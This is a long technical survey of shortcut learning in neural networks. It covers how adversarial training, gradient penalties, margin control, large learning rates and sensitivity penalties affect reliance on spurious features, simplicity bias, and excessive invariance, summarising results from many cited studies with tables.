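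The L2 result also held in other architectures. In a Wide ResNet-50, the largest L2 budget increased the background gap by 50%. But some L∞ versions of that network had smaller gaps than the ordinary one. The theorem can't explain a reduction, because the ordinary model in it doesn't use shortcuts. The gaps may have shrunk because ordinary networks also use faint background textures, which an L∞ attack can easily disrupt. In the linear examples, a penalty did reduce reliance on faint shortcuts.

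The size of the object probably matters too. Fatima and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs, filled in the holes and pasted the objects back at different sizes, on either the original backgrounds or random ones. With centered objects, switching to random backgrounds left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 71% of its original accuracy when the object covered a quarter of the image, 50% when it covered about 14%, and 23% when it covered about 6%. A small object has a small scale in Euclidean length, so the linear theory predicts that an L2 penalty would do the most harm on images with small objects.

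Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, measured reliance on misleading cues, such as water around an otter, using unedited photographs. For each of 357 ImageNet classes, they ranked images by how strongly they showed these cues, then compared accuracy on the ten images with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest. All 89 networks they tested did worse without the cues, by 10 to 30 percentage points. Networks that were more accurate with the cues were generally more accurate without them, but adversarially trained networks were less accurate without the cues than this trend would predict. Their lower accuracy with the cues therefore doesn't alone explain how poorly they did without them.

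This comparison may be biased because the researchers identified the cues using the hidden units of an L2 adversarially trained ResNet-50, and such networks may be especially likely to use some of those cues. The researchers also found that the accuracy gap varied about three times as much between classes as between networks, so the training data seem to affect shortcut reliance more than the training method does.

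### A shortcut that makes a network more robust

If robustness required core features, adding a shortcut to the data should make a network easier to attack. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 images. They tinted most images from the first five classes red and most from the other five green, but gave a minority the opposite tint. They trained ResNet-18 networks normally on these images, then attacked them on test images with the same pattern of tints.

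Networks trained with a stronger link between tint and class were more accurate, especially under attack, where the accuracy gap between the strongest and weakest links was up to four times as large as on clean images. Changing brightness instead of color had a similar effect. On ImageNet-9, realistic backgrounds that matched the class also usually helped networks more under attack than on clean images.

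The tint's size explains this well. Adding 0.25 to every pixel in one color channel moves a CIFAR-10 image by up to 8 in Euclidean distance, which is 16 times the common attack budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can hardly affect the tint but can change many of the details that distinguish one animal from another. In this experiment, high accuracy under attack comes partly from using the shortcut.

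These results don't contradict Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks become vulnerable by using non-robust features, because those features change pixel values much less than tints and backgrounds do.

### Penalizing only the irrelevant inputs

A uniform penalty contains no information about which features are shortcuts. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, add that information by letting people mark the irrelevant parts of each input. For each example, training minimizes

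L + λ Σ_d (A_d ∂/∂x_d Σ_k log p_k)²

plus a small penalty on the weights. A_d is 1 if someone marked input d as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and p_k is the predicted probability of class k. Marking every input would turn this into a uniform gradient penalty.

The penalty covers the log-probabilities of all classes, so a network can't avoid it by becoming more confident. When the toy bird network sees a waterbird on water and the background is marked as irrelevant, the penalty is about 16λ. Doubling the score would raise the penalty to about 64λ, while removing the background weight would reduce it to zero. The bird's weight has almost no effect on the penalty at this input, so the network can keep a large score without using the shortcut.

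Ross and colleagues tested the method on Decoy MNIST, in which each digit image has a small gray square in a random corner. In training, the shade of the square reveals the digit, but in testing it is random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but only 55% in testing. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level that the same architecture reached on ordinary MNIST. Because the test randomizes the shade, it measures reliance on the shortcut directly instead of inferring it from gradients.

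The method may need only a few marked images. In a toy task with two equally good rules based on pixel colors, marking about 5% of the training images was enough to make the network switch rules. When every training batch included marked images, 50 marked images in total were enough, about 0.2% of the data.

Choosing the strength of the penalty is harder than usual, because networks that use the shortcut will score better on validation data that also contains it. The researchers recommend making the penalty about as large as the ordinary loss. When the penalty was much larger, accuracy fell to chance.

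The marks identify locations, so the method can't remove a shortcut, such as an object's color, that occupies the same pixels as the core feature. Like a uniform gradient penalty, it can also miss a ReLU unit that is inactive at the training points.

### Training models that use different features

When nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, another option is to train several models that use different features and let someone choose among them. Ross and colleagues train these models one at a time. They train an ordinary network, mark the inputs where its gradients are largest, and train a second network with a penalty on its gradients for those inputs. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already recovered normal accuracy. When they repeated the process too many times, some later networks began to use the gray squares again.

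Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train all the models together. For every pair of models, they add to the loss

λ ∇g₁ · ∇g₂

where each gradient is that of the model's highest class score. If the models share their early layers, the gradients are with respect to the output of those layers instead of the image. The dot product is large when both models respond strongly to the same changes.

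In the earlier example with the input (y, 3y), two copies of the L2 solution (0.1, 0.3) have a dot product of 0.1. Two models with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1/3) fit the labels equally well, but their weights have a dot product of zero.

Teney and colleagues tested the diversity penalty on collages of four small pictures. Each collage contained a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a photograph, and each picture alone perfectly predicted the label. Networks trained with popular regularizers always used only the handwritten digit. The researchers trained 32 networks per experiment and repeated each experiment five times, and no network scored above chance when only one of the other three pictures matched the label. Training with the diversity penalty also produced models that used patterns the ordinary networks had ignored.

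This method needs no extra information during training, but someone still has to identify the right model afterward. Ordinary validation data contain the same shortcut, so Teney and colleagues suggest using a small set of examples from the new setting or having experts inspect the models. They argue that no regularizer can remove the need for this extra information. If birds and blue skies predict the label equally well, the data could have come from a task about either one.

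A person can also supply the information by choosing the training images. Wang and colleagues retrained only the last layers of five networks, using the 100 images per class with the weakest misleading cues. This reduced the accuracy gap to below 5 percentage points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. One of the five networks was adversarially trained, so its hidden layers must have retained useful information about the core features.

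### Margin control

Networks can use shortcuts even when the core feature predicts every label and no explicit penalty discourages its use. Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent's bias toward the maximum-margin model, described earlier, which has the smallest weights for a given margin. Here, an example's margin is the model's score for it multiplied by its label of ±1.

The theorem applies to the linear task with a core feature, a larger-scale shortcut and many noise inputs. The maximum-margin model relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature if exceptions to the shortcut make up less than a tenth of the data and the shortcut's scale and the number of noise inputs are large enough. Under these conditions, its accuracy on new exceptions is no better than chance.

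A model can memorize one exception with little effect on other examples. If it sets the weights on 298 noise inputs equal to the exception's noise values, that example's margin grows by about 298, while the margins of other examples typically change by only about 17 in either direction. The theorem applies even if there are fewer inputs than training examples, so shortcut learning doesn't require an oversized model.

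Puli and colleagues propose making the margins equal. They prove that when there are fewer input dimensions than training examples, any linear model with the same margin on every example uses only the core feature. To make the margins more equal, they use losses that penalize margins above some threshold. One is spectral decoupling, which penalizes the squared output. Another, σ-stitch, follows the ordinary loss up to a chosen margin u and then mirrors it, so a margin of u + 1 has the same loss as one of u − 1.

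They tested these losses on Waterbirds and two other tasks with shortcuts. In CelebA, gender is a shortcut for hair color, and in CivilComments, mentions of demographic groups are a shortcut for whether a comment is toxic. They also tested Just Train Twice, which trains one model to find likely exceptions and then gives those examples more weight when training a second model. The table shows accuracy on the combination of label and shortcut where each method was least accurate. For the figure before each slash, the researchers chose training settings using validation data with shortcut labels, and for the figure after it, they used only class labels.

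| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Squared output penalty | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| σ-stitch | 81.1% / 76.7% | 75.9% / 74.5% | 67.8% / 66.0% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |

The margin-control losses had the largest advantage over Just Train Twice when shortcut labels were unavailable, which is common in practice. These figures average only two training runs, and some varied considerably, such as the ordinary CelebA result, which had a standard deviation of 9.4 points.

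### Shortcuts that survive margin control

Lim and colleagues argue that large margins can't be the only reason networks rely on shortcuts. Their analysis uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes a network's output on another. The kernel's eigenfunctions are output patterns that the network learns independently, and it learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network, a cluster's eigenvalue grows with its share of the data and its distance from zero. Clusters that fit the shortcut contain most of the examples, so the network learns their pattern first.

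Their result on strong output penalties, described earlier, means that these patterns can still dominate a linear network when its margins are controlled.

The researchers saw the same behavior in a small ReLU network trained on four clusters of points. Adding an output penalty to squared loss left the decision boundary unchanged, but adding it to cross-entropy moved the boundary. At the stronger of two settings, the cross-entropy boundary matched the one for squared loss.

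They also measured how closely labels matched the kernel's leading patterns in a pretrained ResNet-18. On Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on shortcuts matched better than the true labels. This is weaker evidence than the toy experiment because the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. In a more controlled test on digits with a patch in the corner, the match with the shortcut improved as the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels.

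Margin control can therefore help substantially, as it did on Waterbirds, without guaranteeing that the core feature wins.

### Large learning rates

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, can matter as much as an explicit penalty. Puli and colleagues noticed that tuning both it and weight decay changed the worst-group accuracy of ordinary CelebA training by more than 20 points. They suggested that large values make training unstable, which keeps margins from growing too large.

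*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) tested learning rates more systematically. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracies across learning rates. The first four rows give accuracy on test data in which the shortcut was uninformative, and the last row gives worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Lowest | Highest |
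|---|---|---|
| Digits with a color shortcut, ResNet-18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Digits with a brighter digit as shortcut, ResNet-50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
| Photographs with a digit as shortcut, ResNet-18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |
| Photographs with a digit as shortcut, fully connected network | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| CelebA, pretrained Swin transformer | 40.9% | 48.2% |

Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The effect was large in most convolutional networks but almost absent in the fully connected network on the photograph task.

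Barsbey and colleagues propose a different explanation from margin control. Networks tend to learn the shortcut first, so they get conflict cases wrong. A large learning rate then quickly increases the size of the network's scores, so its wrong predictions become very confident and begin to dominate the loss. In the colored digit data, 2.5% of the training examples were conflict cases. If the margin is 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on conflict cases, the conflict cases account for about 10% of the total loss. If the margins grow to 5 and −5, their share rises to about 95%, and training mostly corrects reliance on the shortcut.

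Across the datasets tested, final accuracy correlated strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflict cases during training. There was also evidence against the idea that large learning rates equalize margins. On two datasets of digits, the average losses on ordinary examples and conflict cases were closer to equal at low learning rates, though only slightly closer on one of them.

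If this explanation is right, low sensitivity could sometimes prevent a network from abandoning a shortcut. A tight Lipschitz limit would keep the scores small, so mistakes on conflict cases could not dominate the loss in the same way. But weight penalties, which often reduce sensitivity too, didn't have this effect in Barsbey and colleagues' experiments. On the colored digits, tuning an L2 weight penalty raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 71.7% to 89.7%, and combining a penalty with a large learning rate raised it to 94.3%. ResNets normalize their activations, so the size of most weights has little effect on their outputs. The weight penalty may therefore have worked by making each training step larger relative to the weights, instead of by reducing sensitivity.

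## Does penalizing sensitivity weaken the bias toward simple features?

Neural networks tend to rely on the simplest predictive feature, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shortcuts are often simpler than core features, so a sensitivity penalty might reduce reliance on shortcuts by weakening this bias. In theory, a penalty could either weaken or strengthen the bias, depending on the scales of the features. In the most direct experiments, adversarial training led networks to combine several simple features, but the networks still ignored complex ones.

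### Two opposite predictions

Take a linear feature that equals the label, +1 or −1, and a second feature that is 0 for every negative example and either +1 or −1 for positive ones. The second feature is more complex because its negative examples lie between two groups of positive ones, so separating the classes takes two cuts instead of one.

A network that uses only the linear feature can keep its decision boundary at a distance of 1 from every example. With both features, the nearest examples of opposite classes are √5 apart, so the boundary can stay about 1.12 from every example. With twelve independent features of the second kind, the boundary can stay 2 away. A network that uses all the features can then separate the classes with half the slope that the linear feature alone requires, so a sensitivity penalty should push it toward complex features.

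But using a complex feature also requires the output to rise and fall again as the feature changes. Smooth functions tend to do this less, so penalizing sensitivity might instead strengthen the preference for simple features.

### Networks that ignore complex features

Shah and colleagues, who introduced this measure of simplicity in 2020, built datasets to test how strong the bias is. In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates. One is linear, and in each of the other 49, called slabs, the two classes occupy five alternating bands. Any single coordinate predicts the label perfectly, and the gaps between classes are all 0.2 wide. A boundary that uses only the linear coordinate passes within 0.1 of some examples, while one that uses all 50 could stay at least 0.7 from every example.

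Networks trained on these data used only the linear coordinate. Randomizing it reduced their performance to chance, but randomizing all 49 slabs did not change their answers or the distribution of their scores. Networks could learn the slabs, since those trained without the linear coordinate reached 100% accuracy.

The result held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. In similar tests on fully connected networks, neither dropout nor an L2 weight penalty made a difference. The weight penalty's lack of effect is a hint that lowering sensitivity may not be enough to make a network use complex features, though the penalty limits sensitivity only indirectly.

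The bias persisted even when the simple feature was less predictive. In another dataset, a classifier could reach only 95% accuracy using the linear coordinate, but 100% using any one of 49 seven-band slabs. Shah and colleagues tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network. Even the best networks reached only about 95% and did not use the slabs.

In a test with images, the researchers stacked a handwritten 0 on a photograph of a car, or a 1 on a photograph of a truck. One standard network could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. But four types of network trained on the stacked images all relied on the digit and ignored the photograph.

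Shah and colleagues also prove a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. The data have one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise inputs. With d inputs in total, the network's weights on the linear feature become at least about √d times as large as those on the slab. The proof covers a short period of training, after which the network classifies almost all new examples correctly. It doesn't rule out that the network would use the slab after much longer training.

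### What adversarial training changed

To test adversarial training, Shah and colleagues built a dataset that gave complex features an advantage. Each example had ten five-band slabs and ten more complex seven-band slabs, whose gaps were three times as wide. A classifier could withstand perturbations with a Euclidean length of up to 0.30 if it used only the five-band slabs, and up to 0.62 if it used all twenty slabs. The table gives the results for networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

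| Training budget | Features the best robust classifier needs | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.25 | Five-band slabs are enough | 100% accuracy under attack, using only five-band slabs |
| From 0.30 to 0.62 | Both kinds | 50% accuracy, with or without an attack |

At the smaller budgets, adversarial training made the networks combine several simple features, which widened the margin, as the first prediction suggests. Randomizing the seven-band slabs had no effect, but the networks didn't need those slabs because the simpler ones already provided enough robustness. These results therefore don't show that training missed a better solution to the problem it was given.

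At the larger budgets, the best classifier would have used the complex features, but training produced no useful classifier. A network can get 50% accuracy by giving every input the same answer, which also makes it perfectly insensitive. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse to optimization difficulties. The results for networks with 200 units per layer support this explanation, because those networks had already collapsed at a budget of 0.2, where the simple features would still have been enough.

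So no network in the experiment trained successfully at a budget that required complex features. Raising the budget gradually might avoid the collapse. A gradient penalty might also behave differently, because any reduction in slope lowers it, while a small adversarial budget causes no more errors once the simple features provide enough margin.

On the stacked images, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from about zero to between 98% and 99%, and the paper concludes that the networks still ignored the photographs. (A column heading in its results table implies the opposite but appears to be a mistake, because it also contradicts the paper's tests of ordinary networks.) The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that is almost ten times the 8/255 limit that researchers often use for CIFAR-10. Handwritten digits have enough contrast to survive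 such an attack, but much of the information in a small photograph does not. The networks may therefore have relied on the digit because of its high contrast, whether or not it was the simpler feature.

### Low sensitivity as a kind of simplicity

The second prediction is easiest to examine for functions whose inputs are bits. The average sensitivity of such a function is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer, averaged over all possible inputs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete counterpart of smoothness. Sensitivity is also related to other measures of complexity, such as the depth of the decision tree needed to compute the function.

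One function of nine bits copies a single bit, another gives the majority value, and a third gives the parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas for average sensitivity, the average number of single-bit flips that change the output. For majority, a flip can change the output only if four or five of the bits are ones. This is true of 252 of the 512 inputs, and each has five flips that change the output, so the average is 252 × 5 / 512, or about 2.46.

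| Function of nine bits | Average sensitivity | Inputs where some single flip changes the answer | Flips that change the answer when all bits agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy one bit | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority | 2.46 | 49% | 0 |
| Parity | 9 | 100% | 9 |

Now suppose the nine bits always agree in the training data and the label equals their shared value. All three functions can fit these data, including parity, because nine is odd and zero is even. Majority uses all nine bits, but it is the least sensitive of the three at the training inputs, because flipping one bit leaves eight that still agree. Copying one bit is the least sensitive when averaged over all 512 possible inputs.

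The two predictions can differ because they concern sensitivity at different inputs. A penalty on sensitivity at the training inputs favors combining features that agree on those inputs, while a general preference for low average sensitivity favors copying one of them.

### Transformers and low-sensitivity functions

Transformers have a preference of the second kind even without a penalty. They find parity very hard to learn, although suitable weights for computing it exist. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this by analyzing what happens when a transformer's weights change slightly in a random direction. Suppose the transformer gives answers of +1 or −1 and is wide enough for its depth. On long inputs, the average squared change in its output is then at least about

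average sensitivity / input length

As the input gets longer, this ratio stays at 1 for parity but approaches zero for majority and for copying one bit. Even tiny changes to weights that compute parity on long inputs therefore tend to produce a different, less sensitive function. Hahn and Rofin argue that this fragility makes such weights hard to find through training.

Kövér and colleagues prove that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialized transformer almost certainly computes a function with many inputs where flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Majority has exponentially many such inputs. Parity has none, and neither does copying one bit, so for long enough inputs a randomly initialized transformer almost certainly computes neither function, even though copying one bit has low average sensitivity. Hahn and Rofin note that transformers learn to copy one bit well in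 practice, so this limit may apply only to inputs much longer than those in the experiments.

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured sensitivity in networks trained on real images and text. For images, they added noise to one patch at a time and counted how often the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10, it changed for 8.3% of patches with a ResNet-18 but only 0.5% and 0.1% with two vision transformers, although all the networks had similar training accuracy. The rate was also 8.3% for a convolutional network that divides images into patches, so dividing images into patches doesn't explain the difference. On a paraphrase-recognition task, sensitivity was 0.2% for a transformer and 15% for an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network.

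They also tested which of two cues a small attention network would use. The first cue was a token that appeared only with one label. The second was which of two groups of tokens was more common in the sequence. They measured how often replacing one token at random would change the answer each cue gives.

| Version | Sensitivity of the label-specific token | Sensitivity of the group comparison | Cue the network used |
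|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies of the token; groups differ by 1 | 0% | 28.8% | Label-specific token |
| One copy of the token; groups differ by 7 | 3.4% | 0% | Group comparison |

To identify which cue the network used, the test replaced the label-specific tokens with those of the other label, so that the two cues pointed to different labels. Accuracy fell to zero in the first version and stayed high in the second, which means the network used the less sensitive cue both times. But that cue also had the larger difference in token counts, 3 against 1 in the first version and 7 against 1 in the second. The network may have learned the larger signal first, without any preference for low sensitivity. Both cues are also simple comparisons of counts, so the test doesn't show what happens when the less sensitive feature is more complex.

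### Adding a sensitivity term to a transformer

Vasudeva and colleagues further reduced a vision transformer's sensitivity, either by training it on noisy images or by penalizing changes in its output when they added noise to a random patch of an image. Both methods made the transformer more accurate on corrupted images, especially noisy and blurred ones. But they didn't test whether either method changed which features the transformer used.

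Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence in *Trapped by simplicity* that a sensitivity term can change which function a transformer learns. They labeled bit strings with a target function, then flipped each bit with probability p without changing the labels. They tested whether transformers trained on these noisy strings would still learn the target function.

Noise affects complex functions more than simple ones. Any function of bits is a weighted sum of parities over different groups of bits. Averaging the function over the noise multiplies the parity of a group of k bits by

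(1 − 2p)ᵏ

If p is 0.2, a term that depends on one bit shrinks to 60% of its size, while the parity of nine bits shrinks to 1%. According to Peters and colleagues' formula, for large random functions at this noise level, the best predictor from noisy inputs has an average sensitivity about 31% lower than the target's. Transformers generally learned something close to this smoother predictor, so they did worse on clean inputs.

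Noise doesn't change the best predictor for every target. If the target function is a parity, it consists of a single term, so noise only rescales it and the parity remains the best predictor. Noise can therefore change the best predictor only when the target mixes several terms, and even then it doesn't always do so. For example, majority over an odd number of bits remains the best predictor of itself.

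To separate sensitivity from accuracy, Peters and colleagues chose a target function that was about as accurate on noisy data as a much less sensitive alternative. Ordinary transformers moved toward the alternative. When the researchers added the term −λ × sensitivity to the loss, the transformers learned the target. This term rewards sensitivity, the opposite of a smoothness penalty, although the abstract describes a penalty on high sensitivity. An ordinary sensitivity penalty would presumably have made the transformers prefer the simpler alternative even more.

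The method worked only for a narrow range of λ. It also failed on a majority function of four bits, where the less sensitive alternative was much more accurate on the noisy data. A sensitivity term therefore seems to matter most when two functions fit the training data about equally well.

### Spectral bias and geometric complexity

For real-valued inputs, researchers often measure simplicity by frequency. Spectral bias is the tendency of networks to learn slowly varying parts of a function before rapidly varying ones. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a weak form of it for very wide transformers with a simplified kind of attention. They show that these transformers learn parities over fewer bits at least as fast as parities over more bits, but the proof covers only cases where both numbers of bits are odd or both are even.

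A gradient penalty adds to this bias. Suppose the target is a sine wave of angular frequency ω, and training minimizes the squared error plus λ times the squared slope, both averaged over whole cycles. The best fit is the same wave with its height multiplied by

1 / (1 + λω²)

If λ is 0.01, a wave with ω = 1 keeps 99% of its height, one with ω = 10 keeps 50%, and one with ω = 100 keeps 1%. By this measure, the penalty favors simple functions.

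In *Why Neural Networks Find Simple Solutions*, Dherin and colleagues (2022) define a related measure, geometric complexity, as the average squared Frobenius norm of a network's input Jacobian over the training data. They argue that weight penalties, input noise and several other common training choices keep it low. A Jacobian penalty lowers geometric complexity directly, but so does rescaling alone.

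A network can also have low geometric complexity and a complicated decision boundary. In Shah and colleagues' first dataset, a network could change its output between −1 and 1 entirely within the gaps, where there are no examples. Its slope would be zero at every training point, whether it used the linear coordinate or a five-band slab. Either function would have a Lipschitz constant of 10, since the output changes by 2 across a gap of 0.2.

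The two functions differ only in that the linear one changes once and the slab one changes four times. The slab function's squared slope, averaged over the whole range, is therefore four times as large. A penalty on that average would favor the linear feature, but neither a Lipschitz limit nor a penalty at the training points would distinguish between the two functions.

### A linear shortcut against an XOR rule

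In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove a theorem that shows how strongly gradient descent can favor a simple feature even when all the features have the same scale. Each input in their examples is +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two inputs differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. The third input is a shortcut that usually equals the label, and the rest are noise.

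The theorem applies to a two-layer ReLU network trained on fresh batches of examples. If the share of exceptions to the shortcut shrinks fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on ordinary examples and 0% on conflict cases. This happens even when the network trains on about as much data as it would need to learn the XOR rule if there were no shortcut.

The network learns the shortcut first because its weight on the third input grows exponentially. It soon becomes confident on most examples, so their loss gradients shrink and the XOR feature has little chance to grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that when exceptions make up a constant share of the data, the network eventually learns the XOR rule too, in separate hidden units and without losing the shortcut.

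They didn't add a sensitivity penalty, and the two predictions again differ on what one would do. The shortcut's average sensitivity is 1 and XOR's is 2, so a preference for low average sensitivity favors the shortcut. But if there are no exceptions, a boundary based on either feature alone can be at most 1 away from the nearest example, while a boundary that uses both can be 1.41 away.

A penalty might also keep learning from slowing down. By keeping scores small, it could preserve the loss gradients on ordinary examples and give the network more time to learn XOR. But a strict limit on the slope could prevent the network from fitting rare exceptions, as happened with small clusters in Béthune and colleagues' experiments.

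### When the simple feature is faint

Smoothness and simplicity conflict when a simple feature has a small scale. Suppose a linear cue is 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, while a slab feature has five bands of alternating class separated by gaps of 0.2. Changing the output from −1 to 1 requires a slope of 100 with the linear cue but only 10 with the slab. Under a Lipschitz limit of 10, a network can therefore reach scores of ±1 using the slab but only ±0.1 using the cue. A sensitivity penalty should favor the slab, even though its decision boundary has four pieces instead of one.

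If the background of a photograph is both simpler than the object and larger in scale, however, simplicity bias and a sensitivity penalty both favor the background. A shortcut's simplicity therefore isn't enough to predict whether a penalty will discourage it.

Even when a penalty favors a complex feature, training may not find that feature. Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests a way to test the penalty's effect separately from this problem. They first trained a network to use only seven-band slabs, then continued ordinary training on data that also had a linear coordinate. The network began to use the linear coordinate and relied less on the slabs, but it still used them to some extent, whereas networks trained from random starting weights didn't use them at all. Repeating this experiment with a sensitivity penalty would show whether the penalty can keep a network using complex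 features it has already learned.

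## Can a network become insensitive to changes that matter?

A classifier can also be too insensitive, keeping its answer when the input changes enough to make a different answer correct. Researchers call this excessive invariance. Ordinary networks already have it, and adversarial training can make it worse if the perturbation budget includes changes that people consider meaningful. But it also reduces other kinds of excessive invariance, so whether it helps or hurts depends on which changes researchers test.

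### Why ordinary training permits it

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered input that people label differently from the original but the network responds to in the same way. The toy bird network has such inputs. It gives a waterbird on water a score of 7. If the background value could rise to 2.5, a landbird would also score 7, because −3 + 10 = 7.

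To find such inputs among images, the researchers built a network that discards no information, so it can be run backward from its final values to the image. On ImageNet, 1,000 of the final values serve as logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the logits of one image with the remaining values of another and ran the network backward. The result looked like the second image but had exactly the logits of the first. On both MNIST and ImageNet, they could combine almost any image content with any set of logits. A gradient-based search found similar images for an ordinary ResNet-152, so the problem isn't caused by the invertible design.

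Jacobsen and colleagues blame the loss. Let y be the label, z the logits and n the values that the classifier ignores. The information that an image x carries about its label then splits into two parts:

I(y; x) = I(y; z) + I(y; n | z)

Cross-entropy rewards only the information about the label that the logits carry, not what the values ignored by the classifier would add to it. Once the logits predict every training label, the loss does not push the network to respond to further features, even if those features predict the label equally well.

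In one test, the researchers added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, in a position that revealed the label. A ResNet made no training errors, but when they removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of test digits. To remedy this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored values, and trained the main network to make that prediction impossible. In the invertible network, this reduced the error on digits without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

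### Small changes that alter the label

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested whether robust networks are worse in this respect. They used MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks could withstand large perturbations. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, by changing only a few pixels, they used this procedure:

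1. Slightly rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of other digits, and find the one closest to the 8.
2. Mark the pixels where the two images differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
3. Apply every combination of clusters to the 8 to produce a set of candidates.
4. Keep the candidate that a generative model rates as most plausible for the new digit.

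Successful changes altered a median of 25 of the 784 pixels. When the budget limited how much each pixel could change, the researchers instead moved every pixel as far as allowed toward an image of another digit. One researcher also edited 50 images by hand.

Forty people then each labeled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. By this measure, 55% of the few-pixel changes succeeded, as did 21% of the automated changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and 37% of those of up to 0.4. With hand editing, the success rates were 26% for changes of up to 0.3 and 88% for those of up to 0.4.

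The table shows how often networks agreed with people's new labels on the digits that people relabeled.

| Training | Few pixels changed | Up to 0.3 per pixel | Up to 0.4 per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel budget of 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Of the results for adversarially trained networks, only the 0% comes from changes within the size limit used in training. The sets of images were small, but three other robust models also did worse than the ordinary network. All these networks classified 99% of unaltered digits correctly, unlike those in the excessive-robustness regime described earlier, so the problem did not show up in ordinary test accuracy.

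Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks with a range of budgets and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people. A network trained with a budget of 0.2 was already worse than an ordinary network at detecting meaningful changes of size 0.3, even though it had only 6% accuracy against a standard attack of that size.

A network can be provably robust and still miss changes that matter. One network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The proof is correct, but it defines accuracy as keeping the original label, even when the digit has changed. On the 100 automated examples with the same limit, the network kept the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels 12% of the time.

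MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, so a network could withstand such large changes by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Rounding would remove any change smaller than 0.5, including a new stroke with a brightness of 0.4, which people can easily see.

In a small replication, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023) found that adversarial training reduced agreement with people on hand-edited digits from 80.0% to 57.9%. Adding relabeled digits to the training raised agreement to 71.0% but lowered accuracy under standard attack from 88.9% to 79.0%. People had to label these digits because the earlier algorithm's labels were unreliable.

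### Two classes closer together than the budget

Suppose a single input determines the label. It is 0.1 for positive examples and −0.1 for negative ones, and the robustness budget is 0.3. A classifier that is robust at 0.1 must give the same answer everywhere from −0.2 to 0.4, including at −0.1, where the correct answer is different. So no classifier can be both robust and correct at both points. The conflict begins at a budget of 0.1, half the distance between the classes, because the two ranges then meet at zero.

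This conflict comes from requiring the network to give the same answer over a fixed distance. A limit on the slope alone wouldn't cause it, because that doesn't rule out any decision rule.

If this were the only input and the classes were equally common, adversarial training would visibly fail, because no classifier could exceed 50% accuracy under attack. But suppose the dataset has a second input, which is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, although it has no bearing on the true label. A classifier that uses only the second input is 100% accurate on this dataset, even under attack. However, it misclassifies (−0.1, 1) as positive. The core feature is unusable under this attack budget, so the best choice is a large-scale shortcut.

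Tramèr and colleagues call such shortcuts overly robust features. They suggest that the number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is such a feature, because it helps to identify the digit 8 and withstands changes of 0.4 per pixel. Training with small rotations and shifts as well as adversarial noise made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large noise budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

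The same conflict arises whenever distance under the chosen norm doesn't match difference in meaning. Suppose the closest input to x with a different correct label is at distance d, and another input with the same label as x is farther away. If the network must keep its answer constant only within a budget smaller than d, it can still change its answer on the farther input, even though the correct label is the same. With a budget larger than d, it must ignore a change that alters the correct label. In one ImageNet example, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same Euclidean size is imperceptible.

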